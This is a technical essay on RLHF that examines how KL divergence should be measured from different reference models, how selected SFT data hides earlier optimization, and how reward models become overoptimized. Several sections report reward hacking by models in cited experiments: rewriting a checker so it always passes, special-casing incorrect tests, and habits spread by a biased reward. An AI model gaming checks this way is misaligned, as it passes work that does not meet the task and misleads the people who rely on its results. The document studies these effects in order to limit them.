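One measure is the KL between the two models' distributions of proxy scores. A developer samples many responses to a prompt from each model, scores them, and compares how often the scores fall in each range. The result cannot be higher than the KL between the models' distributions of full responses, which is true of any way of sorting responses. The two KLs are equal if the models differ only because someone selected responses by this score.

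As a small example, divide the plain model's scores on one prompt into quarters. Suppose the SFT model's scores are distributed as follows.

| Score range | Plain model | SFT model | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 25% | 5% | −0.080 |
| Second quarter | 25% | 10% | −0.092 |
| Third quarter | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest quarter | 25% | 60% | 0.525 |

In this comparison, the contributions add up to only 0.35 nats of movement in the score, even if the SFT model is 50 nats from the plain model overall.

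With a pass-or-fail proxy, the score KL can be calculated from just two pass rates. Huan and colleagues' model improved on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 77.2% after SFT and to 87.8% after reinforcement learning, which gives score KLs of at least 0.06 and 0.18 nats. The true values could be higher, because averaging accuracy over many problems hides larger changes on some of them. By this measure, reinforcement learning moved the model further towards correct answers, although in the published KL SFT moved it more than four times as far as reinforcement learning did. Both score KLs are measured from the pretrained model, so they include any gain from learning to present an answer properly.

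### An effective n

The other measure expresses the change as an equivalent amount of best-of-n sampling. If the SFT model's response beats the plain model's under the proxy with probability w, counting ties as half, then the effective n is

n = w/(1−w),

which is the earlier win-rate formula solved for n. A 90% win rate gives n = 9, and the best-of-n formula converts this to 1.31 nats. With a finely graded proxy, no model can reach that win rate with less than about 1.30 nats, so the conversion is close to the minimum.

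In the table's example, the SFT model wins 72.5% of the time if scores in the same quarter count as ties. The effective n is then 2.6, which also corresponds to 0.35 nats.

The earlier calculation for repeated selection can also use an effective n. If an SFT model behaves like best-of-9 and best-of-16 is then applied with the same proxy, the KL divergence measured from the SFT model omits 2.14 nats.

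### Where the narrower measures fail

The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose the pretrained model answers the question only 20% of the time and otherwise continues with unrelated text, while an SFT model trained on unselected data always answers. If the proxy prefers any answer to unrelated text and rates all answers equally, the SFT model beats the pretrained model 90% of the time. Its effective n is 9 and its score KL is 1.61 nats, even though there was no selection among answers. Measured against πplain, its effective n is 1 and its score KL is zero. But using πplain requires a second training run and an unfiltered data set.

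The effective n also may not reflect a small group of extreme responses. Suppose half of an SFT model's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and score in the plain model's top 0.1%, while the other half are ordinary. The win rate is 75%, so the effective n is only 3, which corresponds to 0.43 nats. The score KL is 2.76 nats if the top 0.1% is counted as a separate range, but only 0.31 if the developer divides the scores into quarters. The developer would need thousands of plain-model samples for the prompt to estimate such a narrow range reliably.

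Very high win rates are hard to convert to n accurately, because a few hundred comparisons can barely distinguish a win rate of 98%, which gives n = 49, from one of 99.5%, which gives n = 199. Averaging win rates over prompts causes a further error. If the SFT model wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, the pooled win rate gives n = 2.9, or 0.41 nats, whereas calculating the nats for each prompt first gives an average of 1.80 nats.

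The effective n is also unsuitable for a pass-or-fail proxy, because many comparisons end in ties. A model that always passes has a win rate of only 70% and an effective n of 2.3 against a model that passes 60.4% of the time. The score KL is 0.50 nats, which correctly equals the KL of a perfect filter.

Neither measure distinguishes a better answer from an undeserved high score. To separate the two, a developer could ask independent experts to compare the same pairs of responses. If the SFT model wins 90% of the time under the reward model but only 70% with the experts, the effective n falls from 9 to 2.3. Inconsistent judgements pull any win rate towards 50%, so some of that gap could be noise. The developer would also need to know how often the experts agree with one another.

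## Effects on reward model overoptimization

A policy may begin to overoptimize after fewer counted nats if it starts from a selected reference model rather than an unselected one. The size of this effect depends on how similar the earlier selection is to the later reward model. The best-known measurements of overoptimization don't cover this case, but they provide a curve for estimating the effect.

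### How the true reward rises and falls

To locate the peak of the true reward, researchers need to score a very large number of responses, and paying people to do so is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in for people. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The starting point was a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, and they set its average scores to zero.

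With d = √KL, the gold score under best-of-n sampling closely followed

R = d·(α − β·d),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d·(α − β·ln d).

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes them. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

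One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which scored well under the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. Single prompts are noisy, though, and the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly above "A sponge".

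Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data but stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score.

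Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both in improving the gold score and in damaging it, which is why the researchers warned against comparing methods by KL. A peak's location in nats therefore applies only to the method that produced it. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes overoptimization in DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference data.

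### An earlier peak in counted nats

This calculation is not from Gao and colleagues, but it applies their best-of-n formula to a reference model trained on outputs that were already selected. Suppose that π0 already answers prompts properly, so that only selection matters, and that the true reward peaks at 6.25 nats of best-of-n from π0, or n of about 1,400. A developer trains a reference model that exactly reproduces best-of-16 output, then applies best-of-n to it with the same proxy. The two values of n multiply, so the true reward now peaks at n of about 88, or 3.5 nats measured from the new reference model.

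| Selection already in the reference model | n at the peak | Counted nats at the peak | Share of the peak gain already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,407 | 6.25 | 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 352 | 4.87 | 54% |
| Best-of-16 | 88 | 3.49 | 79% |
| Best-of-64 | 22 | 2.14 | 92% |
| Three rounds of best-of-10 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 99.9% |

The last column shows the share of the peak gain reached at distance d, which is 1 − (1 − d/d_peak)² under the formula. A fourth round of best-of-10 would put the reference model itself past the peak, and any further optimization against the same proxy would lower the true reward.

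The peak comes earlier but is no lower, because the policy at the peak is the same. However, if the developer sets the reward to zero at the reference model, the graph for the best-of-16 case shows only the last 21% of the gain. The reward model then appears to give little improvement before overoptimization begins, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the reward model is poor.

Slightly overshooting the peak reduces the gain very little, because the curve is flat there. Best-of-60,000 sampling from π0 (10 counted nats) still achieves 93% of the peak gain. The same sampling from the best-of-16 reference model achieves 82%, barely more than the 79% that the reference model achieves on its own. That 82% figure is uncertain because the total is then 12.8 nats, which is beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

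The shift could be larger with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues assume in one calculation that d adds up over successive stages, which matches the rule for exponential tilting when the stages use identical proxies. Under this assumption, if the true reward peaks 10 nats from π0 and an earlier stage of the same kind has already moved the reference model 1.84 nats from π0, the peak comes only 3.3 nats from the reference model.

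If a model fine-tuned on best-of-16 winners behaves more like best-of-4, the peak moves only from 6.25 to 4.9 nats.

### Why Gao's curves don't show this shift

Contractors wrote the demonstrations for these experiments, and no proxy reward model was used to select them. Gao and colleagues then trained the proxies on pairs of responses sampled from the fine-tuned policy, so that policy is a sensible place to start measuring optimization. The illustration applies instead when a developer reuses an old reward model or trains a new one that repeats the old one's errors.

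The experiment also cannot detect errors that the contractors and the gold model share, because it treats the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches between labels and what people want are a separate source of overoptimization that their set-up leaves out.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives some indirect evidence about better starting points by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy began with a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. A better reference model therefore doesn't necessarily reduce how far a policy can be optimized before its gold score falls. This fits the view that only earlier selection towards the proxy reduces that distance, although two model sizes are not much evidence.

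Gao and colleagues also calculate what should happen when developers collect fresh labels and train a new reward model between stages. If k stages each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, each stage contributes (d/k)·[α − β·ln(d/k)]. The total is

R = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

The peak moves k times as far out in d, or k² times as far in total KL. Four stages with fresh reward models would therefore peak at 16 times the KL of one stage, whereas four stages with one unchanged reward model would peak at the same total KL as one stage. This result depends heavily on the assumption that α and β stay the same, which requires each new reward model to work as well on an already optimized policy as the first did on the original.

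### Restarting or continuing from an optimized policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated optimization with new reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on demonstrations from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for studying human feedback. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on these choices and optimized the policy with PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

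Overoptimization decreased as the reward models were retrained. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model exceeded about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the SFT model, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The best results came from restarting this way and training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far. Improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

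The three ways of starting a new round had quite different results:

| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The SFT model | Least overoptimization, with the best trade-off between gold score and KL |
| An interpolation between the previous round's starting and final parameters | Steady average improvement, but no recovery for badly overoptimized seeds |
| The previous round's final policy | Overoptimized again in round two, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

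Wolf and colleagues compared the last option with runs that combined preference data in the same way but restarted from the SFT model. Those runs improved in every round, so the failure came from the starting policy rather than the data. The researchers attribute it to a loss of entropy during prolonged optimization, which left the policy's responses too uniform for further training to find better ones.

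This is the clearest evidence that the optimization already in a starting model can limit later training, even with a new reward model trained on that model's own output. KL measured from the latest policy would have been zero at the start of each round, however overoptimized the policy already was. But the experiment used small models and very large divergences, often 50 to 200 nats. PPO had also damaged the starting policies, and it is harsher than fine-tuning on a few selected samples.

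### A flawed test in the SFT data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests the SFT stage more closely. The model receives numbers and must combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It also receives the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both the problem and the checker. The proxy reward is whether the answer passes the checker, and the true reward is whether the expression solves the original problem, which the researchers can verify exactly.

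The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these (roughly 190) used a cheat, such as rewriting the checker to always pass. They fine-tuned models on this set for five epochs, then trained them with GRPO on new problems, using the proxy reward and a small format reward.

Without this SFT stage, only two of eight instruction-tuned models learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning. Several of the others learned to cheat after SFT on the filtered data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated in 96.3% of its greedy responses and 85.0% of its random samples. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated, so the effect depends on the model.

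The control supports the conclusion that the cheating examples were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues removed these examples from the SFT data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the true success rate rose to about 78%, the highest in any of their countermeasure tests.

In a further test, they fixed the SFT set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. With higher shares, the three small models they tested started cheating sooner. In Llama-3.2-3B the share affected only the timing, and all three versions eventually cheated about 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at around 45–52% with the higher ones.

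The filter applied very little optimization. It kept 15,599 of about 16,000 solutions, which is roughly 0.03 nats of selection, so it could have made cheating at most about 1.03 times as common as in o4-mini's unfiltered output. The harm came from what o4-mini, the teacher, was already doing, which nats of selection don't measure.

If the SFT model cheats in 1.2% of its responses, raising that to 85% requires at least 3.3 counted nats. Starting from one response in a million, the same change requires at least 11.3. Only the first fits within the 10-nat figure for summarization. Both starting rates are illustrative, because the experiment reports only that cheating was nearly zero when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning will also sample a cheat that appears once in 80 responses almost immediately, but it may never sample one that appears once in a million.

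The SFT data also appeared to influence how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checker, one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead. These are different models, so the SFT data may not explain the whole difference.

### When filtering out cheating is not enough

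Removing bad responses worked in *Countdown-Code*, but a filter that examines only final answers can leave other influences in the data. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong answer. A system prompt encouraged this cheat, and the model used it in 28% of its solutions.

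The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept those that didn't cheat, and filtered these again with a language model and manual checks, which left 146. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems from the same distribution, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, fine-tuning on honest solutions reduced cheating, as one would expect.

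The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. Half of the selected responses mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though the final code was honest. Because the training data left out the original prompt, the model learned to think about the tests unprompted. A filter that removes 28% of responses applies 0.33 nats of selection against cheating, but the prompt had already shifted all the responses toward it.

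Training on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment covered one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It showed that filtered data can make a reference model worse, but it did not measure how much sooner overoptimization would follow.

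### Goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a reward's mistake can reach a later commercial model through SFT data. It traces a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

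Part of this came from the Nerdy personality's prompt, which asked for playful language. The reward for the Nerdy style also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, it scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which some of the rewarded responses containing the habit become SFT data, which makes the next model more likely to produce it.

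A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing creature words such as "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used these two words more often than GPT-5.4 did. KL measured from GPT-5.5's own SFT model would not have included any part of the habit learned from that data. OpenAI did not publish a controlled comparison with the creature words removed, so the SFT data's share of the increase is unknown. The habit was also mostly harmless and easy to search for, unlike a slight bias towards confident answers.

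### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Measuring KL from π0 rather than from the reference model cannot make a KL budget safe if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. The harmful policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, described earlier, move a small probability c/t to responses that score above a high threshold t, which raises the average reward by about c or more. As t increases, the KL needed to do this shrinks towards zero.

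Suppose the reference model's average reward is zero, and its chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy that earns rewards above 1,000 on 1% of its responses can raise the average by at least about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. The divergence can be only 0.0024 nats for at least the same gain if 0.01% of responses earn rewards above 100,000.

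The theorem applies equally to π0 and πref if both have heavy-tailed rewards. Best-of-n selection cannot remove a heavy tail because it makes the highest-scoring responses up to n times more common. In the first example, a best-of-16 reference model would lower the required KL divergence from 0.15 nats to about 0.12, and both values are far below any usual limit.

The reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences that Starling 7B, an open reward model, would score highly found none that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to the reference model. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out more exploitable sequences.

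The guarantee for light-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* also requires the errors to be independent of quality, so light tails alone are not sufficient for safety. The paper suggests that this condition fails in practice, which would explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Suppose, for example, that quality is normally distributed and the proxy makes large errors only on responses of near-average quality. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores go to near-average responses with large positive errors, so selecting only the top-scoring responses brings quality back to average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range of outcomes, from useful to harmful optimization, depending on whether the goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail.

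In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, starting from an SFT checkpoint. They made the proxy rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Under the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the checkpoint, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which put more weight on large density ratios, gave a steadier relationship between the two scores.

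The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n would choose the same responses before and after it. SFT data selected this way would not reveal that the reward had become heavy-tailed, and a developer might notice the problem only when reinforcement learning began to use the scores' values.

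## Which model to measure from, and how to keep the count

A developer can penalize KL from one model and report it from another. The penalty works best against a model whose behaviour is worth keeping. The count of optimization should start from a model that has had little earlier selection towards the proxy, so the usual SFT model suits the penalty better than the count.

### Three possible anchors

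A KL penalty against the pretrained model π0 preserves the variety of general text, including behaviours that later selection makes rare. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this reference model in its theory, with a base model that gives every response some probability. If the penalty's weight β is zero, the objective no longer depends on π0, and training can erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

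Ziegler and colleagues measured KL from pretrained GPT-2 in their summarization work, and some recent projects measure from the pretrained model, π0, again because they skip SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applies reinforcement learning directly to various open pretrained models, with a KL penalty in the objective. DeepSeek's researchers skipped SFT for R1-Zero because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The run's KL penalty was so weak that we can learn little from it about the effects of a strong one.

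A strong penalty would probably make the model less useful. Suppose π0 answers a question 5% of the time and otherwise continues with more questions, and the reward model scores an answer one point higher. With β = 0.455, as in the two-summary example, the best KL-penalized policy answers only 32% of the time. With β = 0.1, it answers 99.9% of the time. If the reference model already answers every question, the penalty doesn't discourage answering at any β.

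*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a similar conflict in image generators. Users normally run these models with "guidance", a technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. A strong penalty for moving away from the unguided model can pull training towards low-quality pictures, so the paper measures from the guided version. A language-model counterpart would be to measure from π0 with a few worked examples in its prompt. This would need no extra training, and the examples would be the only selected text.

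The second possible anchor is an SFT model trained on unfiltered demonstrations. A penalty against it preserves the model's tendency to answer and the ordinary range of answers from the people who wrote the data. It also pulls the policy towards their mediocre answers, and a developer who normally filters the data has to do another training run. Gao and colleagues used nearly this set-up, with InstructGPT's demonstrations.

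Most developers use the standard SFT model as the reference. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) explains that the penalty should preserve existing knowledge and limit reward hacking, and that a model fine-tuned on high-quality data is a suitable target for both purposes. The reward model is also most reliable on text like the SFT model's, because it learns from that model's answers and, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes, usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer.

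A drawback of measuring from the SFT model is that it may have lost good behaviours. Cha and Cho studied this problem in small models distilled from larger reference models. If the reference model almost never produces a desirable behaviour, the policy rarely samples it, and the KL term penalizes the few samples that do occur. In a toy experiment, the true distribution had eight clusters, the larger reference model covered six, and the distilled one covered three or four. Training towards a chosen cluster worked worse from the distilled model. A test with small SmolLM2 language models gave the same result.

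Selected SFT data could have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of π0's responses are concise, and the proxy spreads them evenly over the bottom half of its ranking. If SFT on best-of-16 winners reproduces their distribution exactly, about three in a million of the resulting reference model's responses are concise. A policy that always answers concisely is 2.30 nats from π0 but 12.7 nats from this reference model. Even with a corrected reward model, a developer would struggle to restore concise answers within a limit of 10 nats from the reference model.

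Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that the choice of reference model mattered little. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO against each of seven reference models of up to 14 billion parameters, and six worked about equally well. They concluded that the reference model mainly keeps the text coherent. However, all seven were instruction or chat models, so the study did not cover a pretrained reference model. It measured how accurately the trained model ranked pairs of responses, not overoptimization.

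| Reference model | What a penalty preserves | Main cost | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Variety and rare behaviours | Pulls against answering and following instructions | Ziegler and colleagues for summarization; *SimpleRL-Zoo*; DeepSeek-R1-Zero at first, then with resets |
| SFT model trained on unfiltered demonstrations | Answering, with the writers' ordinary range | A second training run; keeps mediocre answers | Gao and colleagues, approximately |
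| Usual SFT model | Answering, with the selected style and its errors | Leaves out earlier selection; may have lost good behaviours | Stiennon and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues; most later work |

The usual SFT model is a reasonable default for the penalty, provided the reward model learned from its outputs.

### Reporting a second distance

Reporting KL from π0 as well takes little extra work. A developer who estimates KL from the reference model already has samples from the final policy and only needs to score them with π0. The difference between the two KL values is the uncounted term, which includes changes in format and style.

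A third measurement, from the model trained on unfiltered data (πplain), shows how much selection contributes. Suppose the final policy is 5 nats from πref, 12 from πplain and 60 from π0. The uncounted term is then 55 nats, of which 7 come from selection and 48 from learning to answer in the demonstrations' format and style.

The choice of estimator matters more at these larger distances. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several, all calculated from the ratio α = π/πref on samples from the policy. The simplest, ln α, which InstructGPT used, has the right average but can be negative for individual tokens. DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model used 1/α + ln α − 1, which also has the right average and is never negative.

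With a limited sample, the second estimator can still be far too low. Suppose the reference model writes the fuller summary 10% of the time and the policy writes it 99.99% of the time, so the KL is 2.30 nats. A sample of 100 responses will probably contain only fuller summaries. In that case, the first estimator gives 2.30 nats, but the second gives 1.40 because the sample lacks the rare barer summaries, which contribute most of the average of 1/α. For distances from π0, the plain log-ratio summed over each response is the safer choice.

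Both estimators assume the samples come from the current policy. During training they often come from a slightly older copy, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy.

KL in the opposite direction is also worth reporting. *ARMOR* (2026), which sets the reference to the best model found so far, tracks both directions. The usual KL penalizes responses that the reference model rarely produces, but it can miss a collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts that the reference model already uses. KL in the opposite direction rises sharply when that happens.

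### Pretraining is not a clean zero

Measuring from π0 misses any selection already in π0, and recent pretrained models contain some. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a quality classifier for web pages that was trained with UltraChat and WildChat among its positive examples. Both data sets contain ChatGPT's replies, so a chatbot's writing influenced which web pages the pretrained model learned from. One illustrative sampling curve in the report drops the bottom 40% of pages by quality and includes the top 5% seven times.

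Upstage's Solar Open used stricter filters as pretraining went on, ending with the top 35% of content by educational quality. Relative to the unfiltered pool, this is 1.05 nats per document by the formula for filters. This figure is not comparable to nats per response, and the educational-quality score measured suitability for school teaching rather than what a later reward model would score highly. The synthetic share of the data grew over the same phases, from 10% to the 64% mentioned earlier.

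Training data can contain synthetic text even if the developer doesn't deliberately add any. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Many developers also add a mid-training stage between pretraining and SFT. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen mix. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mix was 6% instruction data, including the SFT set from an earlier project, and about 8% reasoning text, much of it from models such as QwQ and Gemini. The developers also judged candidate mixes partly by how well models performed after SFT, so the "base" model reflects some selection for good results after fine-tuning.

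Other reports describe larger shares:

| Report | Mid-training data |
|---|---|
| Upstage, Solar Open | 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% synthetic, including documents that follow a hard question with two to five model-written solutions |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) | About 60 billion tokens: 40% logic and reasoning, 30% coding and agent data, 30% general chat |
| *EngGPT2* (2026) | Public post-training data sets, restricted to examples with explicit reasoning |
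| *MidTool* (2026) | 20.3 billion tokens of technical text and examples of agents using tools |

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes instruction and question-answer data as increasingly common at this stage. Not every developer prefers synthetic text, however. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared real, synthetic and mixed text for the ordinary-language part of its mid-training mix, and real text gave the best results.

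*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that including instruction data as just 1% of training samples can greatly reduce the instruction tuning a model needs later. This probably also reduces the measured distance between π0 and the SFT model, although the total training towards instruction-following may be no smaller. A low KL from a recent π0 is therefore weak evidence that little optimization happened earlier.

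Mid-training makes π0 a more practical anchor. If it raises the rate at which π0 answers questions from 5% to 90%, the KL needed to answer every time falls from 3.00 nats to 0.11. A developer should name the exact checkpoint used as π0 and, if possible, also report KL from the checkpoint before mid-training. That earlier checkpoint also reflects some selection, but KL measured from it leaves less out.

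### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty, so they have no KL budget. DAPO, a widely copied 2025 variant of GRPO, removed the penalty because useful reasoning may require moving far from the initial model. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, and *F-GRPO* (2026) follow DAPO in omitting it, and Olmo 3's developers also left it out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics exams, was trained without the penalty because two H100 processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

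*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains need penalties of different strengths, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Scaling Up RL* keeps a penalty because it maintained varied output better than DAPO's techniques and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards. It also resets the penalty's reference model.

Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when an exact checker supplies the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit only restricts how much damage a bad proxy can do and "does not repair the proxy itself". That is true, but limiting the damage is still valuable with a learned reward model.

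A developer can measure KL without penalizing it. Ma and colleagues measured it in their unconstrained run, and it rose sharply when the reward collapsed. If the reference model doesn't fit in memory during training, the developer can save some responses from the run and use the reference model to score them afterwards.

The same approach works with a moving reference. Ackermann and colleagues tried keeping the original reference and gradually weakening the penalty, so that the ideal policy at each stage was the same as if the reference had been reset. This worked better than a constant penalty but not as well as resetting the reference. A developer can therefore reset the reference during training and still report KL from the original.

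### A record of selection

A developer can't tell from distances alone which changes came from selection, so they should also record how the reference model's data was produced. For each selected part of the SFT data, the record should include the model that wrote the candidates, the number of candidates n, the acceptance rate of each filter, the number of rounds, and the people or programs that did the scoring.

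Suppose a developer draws ten responses per prompt from π0, keeps the one that reward model A scores highest, and then applies a checker that accepts 40% of these top-scoring responses on every prompt. The reference model reproduces the resulting distribution exactly. Reinforcement learning against reward model B then produces a final policy 5 nats from the reference model.

| Step | Recorded detail | Contribution to KL from π0 (nats) |
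|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Written by π0, one round | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | Scored by reward model A | At most 2.30 |
| Filter | Checker accepts 40% of winners | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning | Scored by reward model B | 5.00 |
| Total | | At most 8.22 |

The filter's entry is exact, but the best-of-10 entry is the upper limit, ln 10 (about 2.30 nats), rather than the usual 1.40 nats. The true best-of-10 contribution will be near that limit if B closely resembles A, but it can be much lower or even negative if B prefers responses that A scored poorly. A developer who wants to stay within 10 nats of π0 would have 6.78 counted nats left.

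The acceptance rate must apply to each prompt separately. If the checker accepts 40% overall but only 5% on a difficult prompt, it contributes 3.00 nats on that prompt, and the limit rises to 10.3.

The 8.22-nat limit also relies on the strong assumption of exact distillation. The limit does not hold for a real SFT model, so the developer should add a direct measurement such as the effective n.

If another model wrote the candidates, the first row should name that teacher and link to its record. If the teacher has no record, the entry should be "unknown" rather than zero. Earlier training runs that supplied data should be recorded the same way. For example, Upstage put successful attempts from preliminary reinforcement learning into Solar Open's SFT data, so the record would also need the rewards from those runs.

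The names of the scorers may be the most useful part of the record. DeepSeek-V3 polished the reasoning and summaries in the first SFT data for DeepSeek-R1, and it also judged the response pairs for the helpfulness reward model. Any stylistic bias in DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have influenced both stages. A developer with a record of the scorers would know to test for this, though the overlap doesn't prove any harm.

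### Reducing the uncounted part

Using different raters or scorers for the SFT data and the reward model leaves the number of nats unchanged but makes shared errors less likely. It requires a second team with its own guidelines, or a second scoring model. No study described here has tested this directly, but the InstructGPT tests with excluded labelers suggest that separate teams would bring limited benefits. A different kind of scorer, such as an exact checker, should share fewer errors with a reward model, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers.

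Correcting a bias takes less effort, but only works if someone has already noticed the bias. DeepSeek's developers made the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across their 66,000 reward-model pairs, which reduces the reward for length even if one model judges everything.

Fresh reward models have better experimental support from Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds, provided that each round restarts from the SFT model. They require new preference labels and more training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning partly because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates the whole process.

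Mixing in unselected data reduces the nats themselves, though less than one might expect. If a share s of the SFT data is selected and the rest consists of ordinary samples from π0, the largest density ratio falls from M to

1 − s + s·M.

In the worked entry, M is 25. Replacing half of the selected data with unselected data lowers M to 13, but lowers the limit on the uncounted term only from 3.22 to 2.56 nats. With 10% selected data, the limit falls to 1.22 nats, but the SFT model gains little from the selection because 90% of the examples are ordinary responses. Ferbach and colleagues showed that mixing can stop the effects of repeated selection from compounding uncontrollably, but their experiments used images. The unselected data also helps by keeping responses that the filter would have removed entirely.

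The simplest option is to reduce n. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-4 lowers the limit from 2.77 to 1.39 nats and needs a quarter of the samples. If scores are normally distributed, it also lowers the average score of the selected data by 0.74 standard deviations. However, when later training uses the same reward model, the developer may recover that score through more optimization, which the KL budget counts. A smaller n therefore makes the KL budget more informative, but it makes the final policy safer only if the developer doesn't compensate with more optimization later.

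A developer can also penalize KL during SFT. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds β · KL(π‖πstart) to the SFT loss, where πstart is the model before fine-tuning. In the two-summary example, suppose every training example is a fuller summary, which π0 writes 10% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal student writes the fuller summary 48% of the time and moves 0.46 nats, compared with 2.30 without the penalty. The penalty requires keeping a second model in memory, and it limits useful changes in format as much as selection.

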